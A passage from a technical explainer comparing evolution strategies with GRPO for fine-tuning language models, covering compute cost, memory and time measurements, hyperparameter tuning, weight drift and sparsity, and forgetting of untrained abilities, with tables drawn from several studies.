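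The estimate for GRPO includes a pass through a reference model, which Hoy and colleagues didn't need because they switched off the KL penalty. It also omits the pass that generates the answers GRPO trains on. Each pass takes about 2PL of compute, so the two errors cancel. If GRPO also recomputed its activations to save memory, it would use 10PL per answer, and the ratio at 100 steps would fall from 3.7 to 3.0. The comparison assumes that answers are equally long under both methods, and it leaves out the compute used to draw the noise and to run the trials for choosing settings.

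A more serious limitation is that the count covers complete runs rather than the arithmetic needed to reach a particular score. On Countdown, mathematics and BoolQ, ES had passed GRPO's score by step 100, and may have done so earlier. On chemistry it was still 6.8 points behind then, so matching GRPO took more than 3.7 times as much arithmetic. GRPO may also have come close to its final score well before its last step.

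The ratio depends heavily on how many answers GRPO generates. Abdi and colleagues had GRPO generate 30 answers for each of 200 prompts, to match the 30 copies in ES, so both methods used 6,000 answers per step. They call the computing requirements comparable because ES reached its best score in a similar number of steps to GRPO on every task except Countdown. But by Hoy and colleagues' formula, if both methods took the same number of steps, ES used only about a quarter as much arithmetic as GRPO. ES could need less computation than GRPO in this experiment and more in the other because GRPO generated a different number of answers in each.

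Giving GRPO as many answers per prompt as ES has copies may overstate the compute GRPO needs. In the first version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues ran GRPO with 8 and with 30 answers per prompt, and its accuracy differed by at most 1.6 points on any of the seven models. This suggests that GRPO needs fewer answers per prompt than ES needs copies.

### Getting more from each answer

Many of the answers in an ES step contribute nothing to the update, because a problem that all the copies solve, or all of them fail, doesn't help to rank them. *DART-ES* describes a way to reduce this waste by giving harder problems more weight in a copy's score. The algorithm measures difficulty with a running average of the share of copies that solve each problem. In the GSM8K experiments, the weight was 0.8 + exp(−3p), where p is the running average. A problem that no copy had solved before would get a weight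 of 1.80 when a copy first solved it, compared with about 1.02 for a problem that half of them solve and 0.85 for one that they all solve.

The algorithm also returns to problems that some copies have solved but most still fail. On GSM8K, problems that only a minority of copies could solve made up 84% to 89% of these repeat visits, depending on the model. They made up only 4% to 41% of visits during ordinary passes through the data. Sun and colleagues reported the following averages for five Qwen and Llama models with up to 3 billion weights:

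| Method | Average GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 63.74% |
| ES | 72.07% |
| GRPO with LoRA | 72.42% |
| GRPO | 73.26% |
| DART-ES | 73.53% |

DART-ES beat plain ES on all five models when both used the same population, noise scale and step size, which is reasonable evidence that plain ES wastes information. Its lead of 0.27 points over GRPO is too small to mean much, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and chance can easily move one model's score by a point. Sun and colleagues also tested DART-ES on programming and instruction following, and on a 14-billion-weight model, but in those tests they compared it only with plain ES and the untrained model.

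### Measured memory and time

Sun and colleagues also measured time and memory during GSM8K training, using four GPUs with 32 GiB of memory each. Times are in seconds per step, and memory is the average peak per GPU in GiB:

| Model | GRPO time | GRPO with LoRA time | DART-ES time | GRPO memory | GRPO with LoRA memory | DART-ES memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 77 | 147 | 38 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
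| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 151 | 252 | 107 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 296 | 419 | 173 | 22.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 110 | 161 | 93 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 278 | 667 | 235 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 17.8 |

DART-ES took 15% to 50% less time per step than GRPO and used 21% to 51% less memory, even though it generated far more answers. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, 60 copies answered 256 prompts each, or 15,360 answers per step. GRPO generated 8 answers to each of 256 prompts, or 2,048.

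The two methods probably performed similar amounts of arithmetic per step. For each answer, GRPO generated the text, ran the reference model, ran the forward and backward passes and recomputed activations, which comes to about 12 PL. For the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the total is about 24,600 PL for GRPO and 30,700 PL for DART-ES. The difference in speed must therefore come largely from how the hardware was used. GRPO moved weights, activations and optimizer data between the GPUs and the host computer to save memory, while DART-ES did not.

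GRPO's offloading makes the memory comparison conservative, because DART-ES did without it, but makes the time comparison less fair to GRPO. At 16 bytes per weight, the training state for a 3-billion-weight model takes 48 GB, or 12 GB on each of four GPUs, so a run with less offloading might have fitted into 32 GiB and finished its steps sooner. LoRA took 2.4 times as long as full GRPO on the larger Llama model despite training far fewer parameters, which suggests a problem with the software set-up.

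Sun and colleagues report the time per step but not the number of steps each method needed on GSM8K. If ES took twice as many steps to reach the same accuracy, even its largest time saving, on the smallest Qwen model, would disappear.

### Tasks with many steps

The theoretical case for ES is stronger when a model must act many times before it receives a score, because the variance of GRPO's gradient estimate tends to grow with the number of choices. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) tests this on agents, models that carry out a task over several turns, for example by operating a web browser. In its main controlled test, the model fills in a Sudoku grid and earns a reward only for completing it. The grid starts with 5, 10 or 15 numbers missing, which sets the minimum number of moves.

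Sina's *当AI智能体学会"越狠越省* (2026), a summary on a Chinese news site, gives these success rates for Qwen3.5-4B. GRPO ran in two configurations, and the figures are for the stronger one:

| Method | At least 5 moves | At least 10 moves | At least 15 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES | 89.58% | 62.50% | 53.13% |
| GRPO | 85.42% | 67.71% | 40.63% |
| PPO | 90.63% | 56.25% | 0.00% |

The gradient methods led on the shorter puzzles, but ES led on the longest. PPO probably collapsed because its value model, which has to predict the final score partway through a puzzle, learns little when nearly every attempt fails. ES's lead over GRPO is less certain than its lead over PPO. Every percentage in the table is a whole number of 96ths, so the test probably consisted of 96 attempts. If so, ES completed 51 of the longest puzzles and GRPO completed 39, a difference that could be partly due to chance.

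ES also took less time on the longest puzzles. According to Sina, training took 9.4 hours with ES and 19 hours with GRPO, although ES used 32 copies and GRPO sampled 8 attempts. By Hoy and colleagues' formula, the two methods need the same amount of arithmetic at these settings, since 32 × 2 and 8 × 8 are both 64. ESSA and EGGROLL were also faster than GRPO in their own comparisons.

Sina's memory figures show a larger gap than those for DART-ES. The article gives 89.4 GB for PPO, 58.88 GB for GRPO and 8.41 GB for running the 4-billion-weight model without training it, which is roughly what ES needs. It also gives nearly the same figures for a 27-billion-weight model, which must be a mistake, because the weights alone would take up 54 GB at 2 bytes each. Even for the smaller model, 8.41 GB leaves almost no room beyond the weights, and generating many answers at once requires additional memory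 for the tokens already produced. In the DART-ES measurements, the 3-billion-weight Qwen model used 12.8 GiB per GPU, about twice the size of its weights.

### Spreading the work across machines

With enough machines, elapsed time depends mainly on how many steps must run one after another. Hoy and colleagues' ES runs had 100 such steps and their GRPO runs had 80. An ES step can generate all 6,000 of its answers at the same time, so generating 15 times as many answers need not take 15 times as long. Each step still takes at least as long as its slowest answer takes to generate.

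Qiu and colleagues argue that ES can easily use more GPUs because the population can grow with the number of machines. But in Dailey and colleagues' tests, the improvement per step levelled off at around 30 copies, so a larger population shortens a run only if the step size grows too, which may require new trial runs. Splitting each copy's prompts among several machines avoids this problem because it leaves the algorithm unchanged.

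Qiu and colleagues also point out that gradient training becomes harder to engineer as models outgrow a single device. ES avoids most of the communication between machines only if every machine calculates the update itself. The implementation in *DART-ES*, like Qiu and colleagues' pseudocode, instead sends the new weights from one machine to the others. For a 4-billion-weight model, that is 8 GB per machine after every step. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, sending 8 GB would take almost 11 minutes, whereas 30 scores would arrive almost at once.

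### Trial runs and sensitivity to settings

A method that works with standard settings can use less compute overall than one that needs several trial runs, even if each of its runs uses more. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings for all seven Countdown models. For each gradient run, they tried a small grid of learning rates and KL penalties and kept the best. They report that reinforcement learning made little progress unless these values were right. They also note that GRPO depends on less obvious choices, such as how to adjust for answer length and where to apply the KL penalty. This supports their case that ES is easier to use, but it also means tuning only two settings can leave GRPO far below its best.

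Abdi and colleagues used one group of settings for all their GRPO runs and another for all their ES runs, and GRPO still did better in seven of eight comparisons. So GRPO isn't always as fragile as the Countdown experiments suggest, at least when the software is well tested and the settings are already tuned.

ES settings also vary between studies. Qiu and colleagues used a noise scale of 0.001 on Countdown, with a step size half as large. Hoy and colleagues kept the same ratio of step size to noise scale, tried noise scales of 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0015, and chose 0.0015. Sun and colleagues used noise scales of 0.0012 to 0.0015 on GSM8K, but set the step size to a sixth of the noise scale and varied the population size between models. The useful noise scales are close together, which makes a first guess easier, although the studies cover a limited range of models and tasks.

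*DART-ES* reverses the usual imbalance in tuning, with different settings for its own method on different models but a fixed learning rate of 0.000001 for full GRPO. Hoy and colleagues tested four learning rates on their own model, including that one, and selected a rate ten times higher. The best rate may differ between models and tasks, but GRPO might well have improved with a similar search.

ES seems to need more careful tuning on long tasks. The *Agentic ESOpt* method gradually reduces the noise scale during training. According to Sina, removing this schedule lowered success on the 15-move puzzles from 53.13% to 42.71%, just above GRPO's 40.63%. *Agentic ESOpt* also reports that doubling the population raised a 4-billion-weight model's final success rate by 677% but made no difference to a 9-billion-weight model, so the same population size can work for one model and fail badly on another.

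Hoy and colleagues' arithmetic shows how much tuning can affect the total. If each trial were a full run, testing four learning rates for GRPO would take about 1.29 million PL, slightly more than the 1.2 million for one 100-step ES run. ES would then need less than GRPO only if its standard settings worked the first time. Hoy and colleagues tested three settings for ES, which would bring its total to 3.6 million. Shorter trial runs would reduce both totals.

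### When extra answers are worth the price

ES makes most sense when the available hardware can run a model but can't train it with gradients. A model with 14 billion weights takes up 28 GB at 2 bytes per weight, while full gradient training needs 224 GB at 16 bytes per weight, not counting activations. The main alternatives are LoRA and offloading. In the DART-ES measurements, LoRA came within 0.6 GiB of DART-ES on the smallest Llama model but needed 6 GiB more on the largest Qwen model. ES can therefore save little memory compared with a well-chosen gradient method.

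The cost of scoring matters as much as the hardware. A program can check a Countdown answer with very little computation, so scoring 600,000 answers adds little to the computing time needed to generate them. If a paid service charged a tenth of a cent to judge each answer, scoring would cost $40 for Hoy and colleagues' GRPO run and $600 for their ES run. With human judges, or a slow simulation for each answer, the extra scoring ES needs could easily outweigh any saving in memory. ES is a better fit for tasks where automatic scoring is cheap and many machines would otherwise be idle.

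All these comparisons are with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to generate answers, and a forward and backward pass over one example takes about 6PL of compute. Three passes over 200 worked examples would take 3,600PL, about 1/300 of the compute for Hoy and colleagues' shorter ES run if the examples were as long as the generated answers. Where good examples already exist, ES would need to offer some advantage other than lower compute.

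## How far the weights move

In published comparisons, ES moved the weights about 40 to 1,000 times as far from the base model as GRPO did. These distances give no sign that ES disturbs the rest of the model less than reinforcement learning does, which might have justified the extra answers it needs. However, most of the distance comes from random movement that doesn't affect the score and so isn't corrected, which makes distance a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

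### Distance, sparsity and rank

Weight drift is the straight-line distance between the fine-tuned weights and the base model's, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each weight. If only two weights move, by 0.3 and 0.4, the drift is 0.5. Small changes add up in a large model. If each of 4 billion weights moves by 0.001, the drift is about 63. Some studies report relative drift, which is the drift divided by the base weights' straight-line distance from zero.

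Sparsity is the share of weights that fine-tuning leaves unchanged or changes by less than a chosen tolerance. A sparsity figure therefore means little without the tolerance used to calculate it.

The stable rank of a change to a weight matrix is the sum of the change's squared singular values (the strengths of its rank-1 patterns) divided by the square of the largest. A change made of ten equally strong patterns has a stable rank of 10. A change made of one pattern with a strength of 10 and ninety-nine with a strength of 0.1 has a stable rank of only 1.01, although its ordinary rank is 100.

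Behaviour has to be measured separately from these quantities, with tests on other tasks or the KL divergence. In the two-weight example, w₂ could move any distance without affecting the score. A short movement can also have a large effect, as GRPO's results on Countdown show.

### ES and GRPO side by side

Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with ES and with GRPO. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. Around 95% of the GRPO model's weights had changed by less than 0.000001, while ES had changed most weights in nearly every part of the network. This comparison covers one model and one task.

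Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in a row, using 100 ES steps or 80 GRPO steps for each. They measured the total change from the base model after each task, with a tolerance of 0.00001 for sparsity:

| After training on | ES drift | GRPO drift | ES sparsity | GRPO sparsity | ES stable rank | GRPO stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 87.28 | 1.00 | 3.8% | 88.0% | 1,100 | 60 |
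| Mathematics | 122.76 | 1.15 | 2.9% | 88.0% | 1,090 | 70 |
| Chemistry | 149.99 | 1.65 | 2.4% | 87.7% | 1,084 | 89 |
| BoolQ | 173.00 | 1.84 | 2.1% | 87.7% | 1,078 | 103 |

Training on Countdown moved the typical weight by about 0.0014 with ES and 0.000016 with GRPO. The two methods raised Countdown accuracy by similar amounts, and GRPO stayed this close to the base model without a KL penalty.

Ba and colleagues found a smaller gap. In four models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. The relative drift was 1.9% to 4.2% for ES and 0.05% to 0.10% for GRPO. Their ES step size was a third of the one Hoy and colleagues used. The ratio of ES drift to GRPO drift depends on the settings of both methods.

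In a separate Countdown run by Hoy and colleagues, ES had moved the Qwen model's weights about 72 times farther than GRPO by step 79. Their paper gives the ratio as 5,200, but that compares squared distances, and 72 is its square root.

### Number precision and GRPO's sparsity

GRPO's high sparsity fits a wider pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and related preference-training methods left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, within a tolerance of 0.00001, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changes from reinforcement learning had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with the low stable rank in the table, because ordinary rank counts weak and strong patterns equally.

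Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most training software runs the model on bf16 numbers, which are spaced further apart at larger values, so a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size is lost in rounding. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each GRPO step, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same. A typical Adam update at their learning rate is about 0.000003, while the rounding threshold for a weight of 0.02 is about 0.00008.

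The small updates aren't necessarily lost, because they can accumulate in the 32-bit master copy of the weights until the bf16 value changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same dependence on precision for a 30-billion-weight model under five reinforcement learning set-ups, with weak sparsity in the 32-bit weights and strong sparsity after conversion to bf16. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that training entirely in 32-bit removes the sparsity.

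Precision doesn't fully explain why reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a measure of sparsity designed for bf16 and still finds that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. This is possibly because reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning rates, so fewer of its updates cross the rounding threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues instead emphasize the training data, arguing that learning from answers close to what the model already writes should require less change. Comparisons of published models can't easily separate these explanations, because the models differ in both learning rate and training data.

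The same rounding threshold affects the comparison with ES. At Hoy and colleagues' settings, chance alone moves a typical weight by about 0.00014 per ES step, which is enough to change a bf16 weight of 0.02. Their GRPO learning rate started at 0.00001, which is far too low for a single update to change that weight. Some of the difference in sparsity therefore reflects the size of each method's steps relative to the gaps between bf16 values, so the difference is weak evidence that GRPO selects the weights that matter for a task.

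Rounding can't explain the difference in drift, though. Adam's learning rate fell steadily to zero over the 80 steps. Even if Adam had moved every weight by the full learning rate at each step, always in the same direction, the drift would have been about 25, compared with 87 for ES.

### A small useful movement and a random walk

Hoy and colleagues explain the drift by separating the small useful movement in each ES update from the random movement caused by using a finite population. Later updates correct random movement that lowers the score, which keeps it within limits, but random movement in directions that don't affect the score goes uncorrected and accumulates.

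The expected drift follows in three steps:

1. With z-scores, the random part of one update has a variance of α²/N for each weight.
2. Each step draws new noise, so the variances add up. After T steps, the variance for each weight is α²T/N.
3. The squared drift is the sum of the squared changes to all d weights, so its expected value is α²Td/N.

For the Countdown run, α was 0.00075, T was 100, d was 4.02 billion and N was 30. The formula gives a squared drift of about 7,540, or a drift of 86.8; the measured drift was 87.3. For 200, 300 and 400 steps it gives 122.8, 150.4 and 173.6, all within 1% of the measured values in the table. The drift doubled when the number of steps quadrupled, as expected for a random walk, even though the model was learning a different task every 100 steps.

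Hoy and colleagues also followed two models for 500 steps each on one task. The squared drift grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps. Its rate was 3.6% below the formula's prediction for the Qwen model and 2.4% above it for Llama-3.2-3B, though they didn't adjust any value in the formula to fit the data. GRPO's drift, by contrast, levelled off within about 50 steps.

The random walk also explains the high stable rank. Independent noise puts similar strength into many patterns, and the useful part of the update is too small to stand out among them.

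The formula allows a comparison that the paper doesn't make. The distance from the current weights to a typical noisy copy is σ√d, which is about 95 at these settings. When α is half of σ, the expected drift is

(σ/2) × √(Td/N) = σ√d × √(T/4N)

At T = 4N, which is step 120 with a population of 30, the trained model is as far from the base model as the noisy copies in the first step were. After 300 steps it is about 1.6 times as far. These figures are calculated from the random-walk formula and are not findings by Hoy and colleagues. The number of steps needed to reach the same distance as the noisy copies depends on the step size, α. Ba and colleagues used an α of one sixth of σ with 32 copies, and at those settings the distances would match after 1,152 steps.

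The trained model can perform differently from the first noisy copies even when its weights have moved the same distance, because those copies are random guesses, while the trained model also contains the useful movement from every step. But training doesn't select for abilities that the score doesn't measure, so for those abilities a random copy at the same distance may be a reasonable comparison.

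### Larger populations, fewer steps and smaller steps

Drift is proportional to the step size and to the square root of T/N. For the 100-step run, any one of these changes would halve the drift to about 43:

- increasing the population from 30 to 120
- stopping after 25 steps
- halving the step size to 0.000375.

The larger population must generate four times as many answers per step, and the other two options make less progress on the task.

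A fairer comparison holds progress constant. With a linear score, the expected useful movement is α per step, or P = αT over a run. Substituting P/T for α in the drift formula gives

squared drift = P²d/(NT)

NT is the total number of noisy copies scored during the run. For a given amount of useful movement, the drift depends only on this total, as in Cho and Han's result for ES without z-scores. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps reduces the drift by a factor of 1.4. Doubling the population at the original step size has the same effect. Either change doubles the number of answers.

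Keeping drift low therefore takes a lot of compute. The Countdown run scored 3,000 copies. To make the same useful movement with a drift of 1, like GRPO's, ES would have to score about 7,500 times as many, or 23 million. This is only a rough estimate because it assumes a linear score and a constant gradient direction, but it does show that tuning the population size or step size can't bring ES anywhere near GRPO's drift with a similar amount of compute.

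### The line between the two solutions

ES and GRPO also move the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Hoy and colleagues measured the cosine between the two changes in the Qwen model as 0.00010 after Countdown and 0.00027 after all four tasks. Both values are larger than the 0.000016 typical of random directions.

In their theory, the useful part of the ES change is comparable to the whole GRPO change, and random movement hides it. The measured angle doesn't fit the simplest version of this theory. If the ES change were GRPO's entire change plus unrelated noise, the cosine between the two changes after Countdown would be 1.00/87.28, or about 0.011, more than 100 times the measured value. ES also couldn't have moved that far in GRPO's direction, because its expected movement in any fixed direction is at most α per step, or 0.075 over 100 steps, while GRPO moved by 1.00. Either ES improved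 the score by moving in partly different directions, or much of GRPO's short movement was also unnecessary.

Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the two finished models in ratios of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25, and tested each mixture on the four trained tasks. The mixtures did not show the sharp drop in accuracy expected between models on separate peaks, and they often matched or beat the two original models.

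The GRPO model is so close to the base model that the line from the ES model to the GRPO model is nearly the line from the ES model back to the base. Moving along it gradually removes the ES change while adding GRPO's much smaller one. The test therefore shows that the ES model doesn't need its full displacement to stay accurate, provided that GRPO's change replaces what is lost. The test used only three intermediate points, so it could have missed a narrow drop in accuracy.

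In another test, Hoy and colleagues moved the base model's weights different distances along each method's update direction. Accuracy on the trained task rose within a very short distance along GRPO's direction and fell soon after passing the trained model, but it rose gradually over a much longer distance along the ES direction. Moving along the ES direction lowered scores on general benchmarks about as much as moving in a random direction, while moving along GRPO's lowered them more per unit of distance. A large movement under ES can therefore affect behaviour about as much as a small one under GRPO.

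### Where the theory simplifies

The full theory treats the score as a quadratic function and assumes that the spread of the copies' scores stays fixed during training. Real scores jump when a token changes, and their spread changes as the model improves. The theory also models GRPO as noise-free gradient descent, leaving out GRPO's random sampling, Adam and the limit on each update.

The drift formula works well for the large weight matrices, which hold nearly all the weights. In both models, the rate of squared drift in every large matrix was within 10% of the prediction. The formula works badly for the normalization weights, a small group that rescales the numbers passing between layers. Many of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, which Hoy and colleagues attribute to curvature pulling the weights back. One group of normalization weights in the Qwen model didn't move at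 all in 500 steps. Rounding could explain this, but curvature alone couldn't, because random noise would still move the weights slightly.

Hoy and colleagues take the close fit as evidence that the landscape is flat in nearly all directions. The drift alone is weak evidence of that, because curvature too small to pull the weights back noticeably can still lower the score a lot when added up over billions of directions. In their model, each step pulls a weight back by a fraction ασλ/s, where λ is the curvature and s is the spread of the copies' scores. Suppose s is 0.02 and every direction has a curvature of 0.0002. Over 100 steps, the pull would reduce a weight's displacement by only about one millionth, but the loss in score, which is half the curvature times the squared drift, would be about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

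The measured drift does not show whether the weights' movement harmed the model. The accuracy tests provide evidence that it did little harm to the trained tasks, but only separate tests can show whether it harmed other abilities.

### Functional sparsity

Ba and colleagues tested how much of the ES change a model needs in order to keep its improvement. They took fully trained ES models, reset the weights with the smallest changes to their base values, and measured accuracy again with 32 sampled answers per problem. They trained and tested three of the models on GSM8K. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, trained on a different set of mathematics problems and took the MATH-500 test. The last two columns give accuracy after resetting about 78% and 93% of the changed weights:

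| Model | Base | Full ES | 78% reset | 93% reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 70.3% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.7% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 91.8% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 80.9% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 82.2% |

With 78% of the weight changes removed, the three models that had improved kept nearly all of their gains. With 93% removed, the Llama model lost about four fifths of its gain, while the other two kept more than half. ES hadn't improved the largest Qwen model, so there was no gain to test.

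ES changes almost every weight, but a small subset with the largest changes accounts for most of the improvement. Ba and colleagues call this functional sparsity.

A random walk also produces many small changes and a few large ones, so the results don't require a special subset of weights. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0008 would put 47% of the changes below 0.0005, 79% below 0.001 and 94% below 0.0015. The measured shares in the Llama model were 48%, 78% and 93%.

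The small changes also account for little of the drift. Resetting 78% of the changed weights in the Llama model reduced its relative drift only from 4.2% to 3.5%, which leaves 69% of the squared drift. If the useful movement were spread evenly over all the weights and tiny compared with the noise, the large changes would still contain more than their share of it, because a useful push upward makes a large upward change slightly more likely than a large downward one. For bell-shaped noise, the share of useful movement that survives the reset would equal the surviving share of squared drift, about 69%. Evenly spread learning could therefore produce a similar result, though this calculation is not in the paper. Resetting the same number of weights at random would be a useful comparison, because it would keep only about 22% of both the useful movement and the squared drift.

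The location of the largest changes is better evidence that some weights behave differently. Normalization weights made up 72 of the 100 largest ES changes in the Llama model and 80 of the 100 largest in the distilled model, although they are a tiny fraction of all weights. In the Llama model, GRPO's 100 largest changes were all in the table that turns tokens into numbers, while in the distilled model they were all in the final layer, which produces token probabilities. Ba and colleagues suggest that ES adapts a model by rescaling and redirecting its internal signals. Rounding may also contribute to this pattern, because large weights stored in bf16 can change only in large steps.

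The reset test shows that a model can lose most of its individual weight changes and still perform the trained task almost as well. Those changes added to the drift but were not necessary for the improvement. The test measured only mathematics, so the changes could still have affected other abilities.

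## Forgetting of earlier abilities

ES usually lowers a model's accuracy on some tasks that the training didn't cover, and in most direct comparisons it lowers accuracy more than GRPO does. The average loss is a few percentage points and varies widely between runs. The loss nearly disappears when researchers limit the random movement of the weights, so most of it seems to come from the way ES searches rather than from learning the new task.

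### Three meanings of forgetting

McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, when they showed that a neural network can rapidly lose what it has learned once it starts training on something else. Papers on ES use the word "forgetting" for three different results:

- a lower final score, when the finished model does worse on an old task than the base model did
- a temporary dip, when accuracy on an old task falls during training and comes back before the end
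- a lasting loss, which more training doesn't undo.

Suppose a model scores 64% on an old task before training, 56% after 300 steps and 64% after 500. A researcher who tests it only at step 300 would report an 8-point loss, while one who tests it only at the end would report none. A lasting loss is harder to establish than a dip or a lower final score, because researchers would have to continue the training, then retrain the model briefly on the old task and see how quickly the ability returned. The comparisons of ES with GRPO mostly report final scores and dips.

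### Training long after the task is learned

Abdi and colleagues were the first to report forgetting under ES. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with ES and with GRPO, and tested the saved versions on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible of four endings to an everyday scene. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its highest value by about step 200, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value in the run. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level.

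Most of the later steps therefore did harm without improving the model at Countdown, and stopping earlier would have avoided some of the loss. Abdi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one old task and that a population larger than 30 would have made their results more stable. Their GRPO runs included a small KL penalty, which may have kept them steady.

### Four tasks in a row

Hoy and colleagues trained GRPO without a KL penalty, and it still retained earlier abilities better than ES. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ in turn, at first running ES for 300 steps per task. Accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply as the sequence went on, so they cut the budget to 100 steps, which is the budget behind the results below.

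After each task, they tested the model on two benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. MMLU covers general knowledge, and IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions about the form of its answer:

| After training on | MMLU: ES | MMLU: GRPO | IFEval: ES | IFEval: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 77.5% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Countdown | 77.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
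| Mathematics | 76.2% | 77.5% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Chemistry | 74.6% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| BoolQ | 73.8% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

ES's MMLU score fell at every stage, while GRPO's ended slightly above the base model's. On IFEval, ES did better than GRPO. The MMLU result is stronger evidence because the fall was steady and MMLU has thousands of questions. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so a two-point change is about 11 prompts. Hoy and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for either benchmark.

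They describe ES with 100 steps per task as comparatively stable on the four trained tasks, but their detailed results show a drop on Countdown. Average Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 74.5% just after training on it to 64.9% after the other three tasks, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points across three seeds. Under GRPO it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. When they repeated the sequence once with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 37.4% to 20.3%, a loss of about half of what the model had gained. Under GRPO it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

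ES also helped somewhat on tasks the model had not yet been trained on. Chemistry accuracy rose from 63.8% to 69.5% during the Countdown and mathematics stages, whereas under GRPO it fell from 62.8% to 61.6%.

Hoy and colleagues also measured how far each stage moved the model's output probabilities, using KL divergence. For each seed, they divided the average shift on the three untrained tasks by the shift on the trained task. A ratio of 0 would mean training changed only the answers to the trained task, and a ratio of 1 would mean it changed the others just as much. The ratio averaged 0.53 for ES (standard deviation 0.41) and 0.23 for GRPO (standard deviation 0.11). The gap of 0.30 is only a little larger than its standard error of about 0.24, so results from three seeds don't establish that the ratios differ.

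The methods differ more clearly in the size of the shifts than in the ratio. Over all four stages, the median shifts on the other tasks add up to about 1.42 for ES and 0.28 for GRPO. During GRPO's chemistry stage, however, the shift on BoolQ reached 4.43 in one seed, compared with a median of 0.04, and average BoolQ accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.1%. Training on BoolQ then raised it to 89.8%.

### Dips, recoveries and GRPO's losses

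In May 2026, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab, including Qiu, replied with *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* (Schweighofer, Hayes et al., 2026). They argue that ES makes performance drift, but that the drift often reverses, and that GRPO can cause forgetting too. They trained models for 500 steps on 200 examples of Countdown, GSM8K or ProofWriter (logic puzzles), then tested them on the tasks they hadn't been trained on, including HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), ARC-Challenge (school science) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

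In the Countdown run shown in detail, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 8 points on HellaSwag over the first 300 steps and recovered them by step 500. MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge accuracy also dipped and recovered, while ProofWriter accuracy rose and then returned to its starting level. The model wasn't being trained on any of these tasks, so the knowledge behind the recovered answers must have remained in the weights.

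Their averages are weaker evidence that forgetting is temporary. Over three such runs, the HellaSwag score ended 8.2 points below the base model's on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0. If the run that recovered is one of the three, the other two ended about 12 points down on average. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Abdi and colleagues had used, the score ended 9.7 points down, so a second laboratory reproduced the original finding.

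The table gives the average change in accuracy on six untrained tasks at the end of training, in percentage points. ES used 30 copies:

| Model | Countdown: ES | Countdown: GRPO | ProofWriter: ES | ProofWriter: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | −3.2 | +3.1 | −2.2 | +1.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | −5.2 | +0.5 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −3.4 | +0.5 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
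| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | −4.4 | −1.3 | −3.9 | +1.9 |

ES ended below the base model in all eight cases and GRPO in three. Schweighofer and colleagues are right that GRPO can cause forgetting. Their clearest example is the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, which lost 10.1 points on GSM8K when GRPO trained it on ProofWriter, but that is the only case in which GRPO's average was worse than ES's. In the first row, GRPO's advantage may come partly from learning less, because it raised Countdown accuracy by 17.3 points, compared with 36.9 for ES.

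Some of the measured losses may reflect a change in how the models write their answers. On HellaSwag, the scoring program takes the first digit from 0 to 3 anywhere in the reply as the model's choice, so "Of the 3 endings that fit, ending 1 is best" would count as ending 3. On MMLU-Pro, the program capitalises the reply and looks for "answer is" followed by a letter. If it finds none, it takes the first standalone letter from A to J, so a reply that opens with "A careful reading" counts as answer A. A model that has learned from Countdown to write out its working could therefore lose points on these tests even if it chose the right answer as often as before. Schweighofer and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show how many points were lost this way.

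### Pulling the weights back

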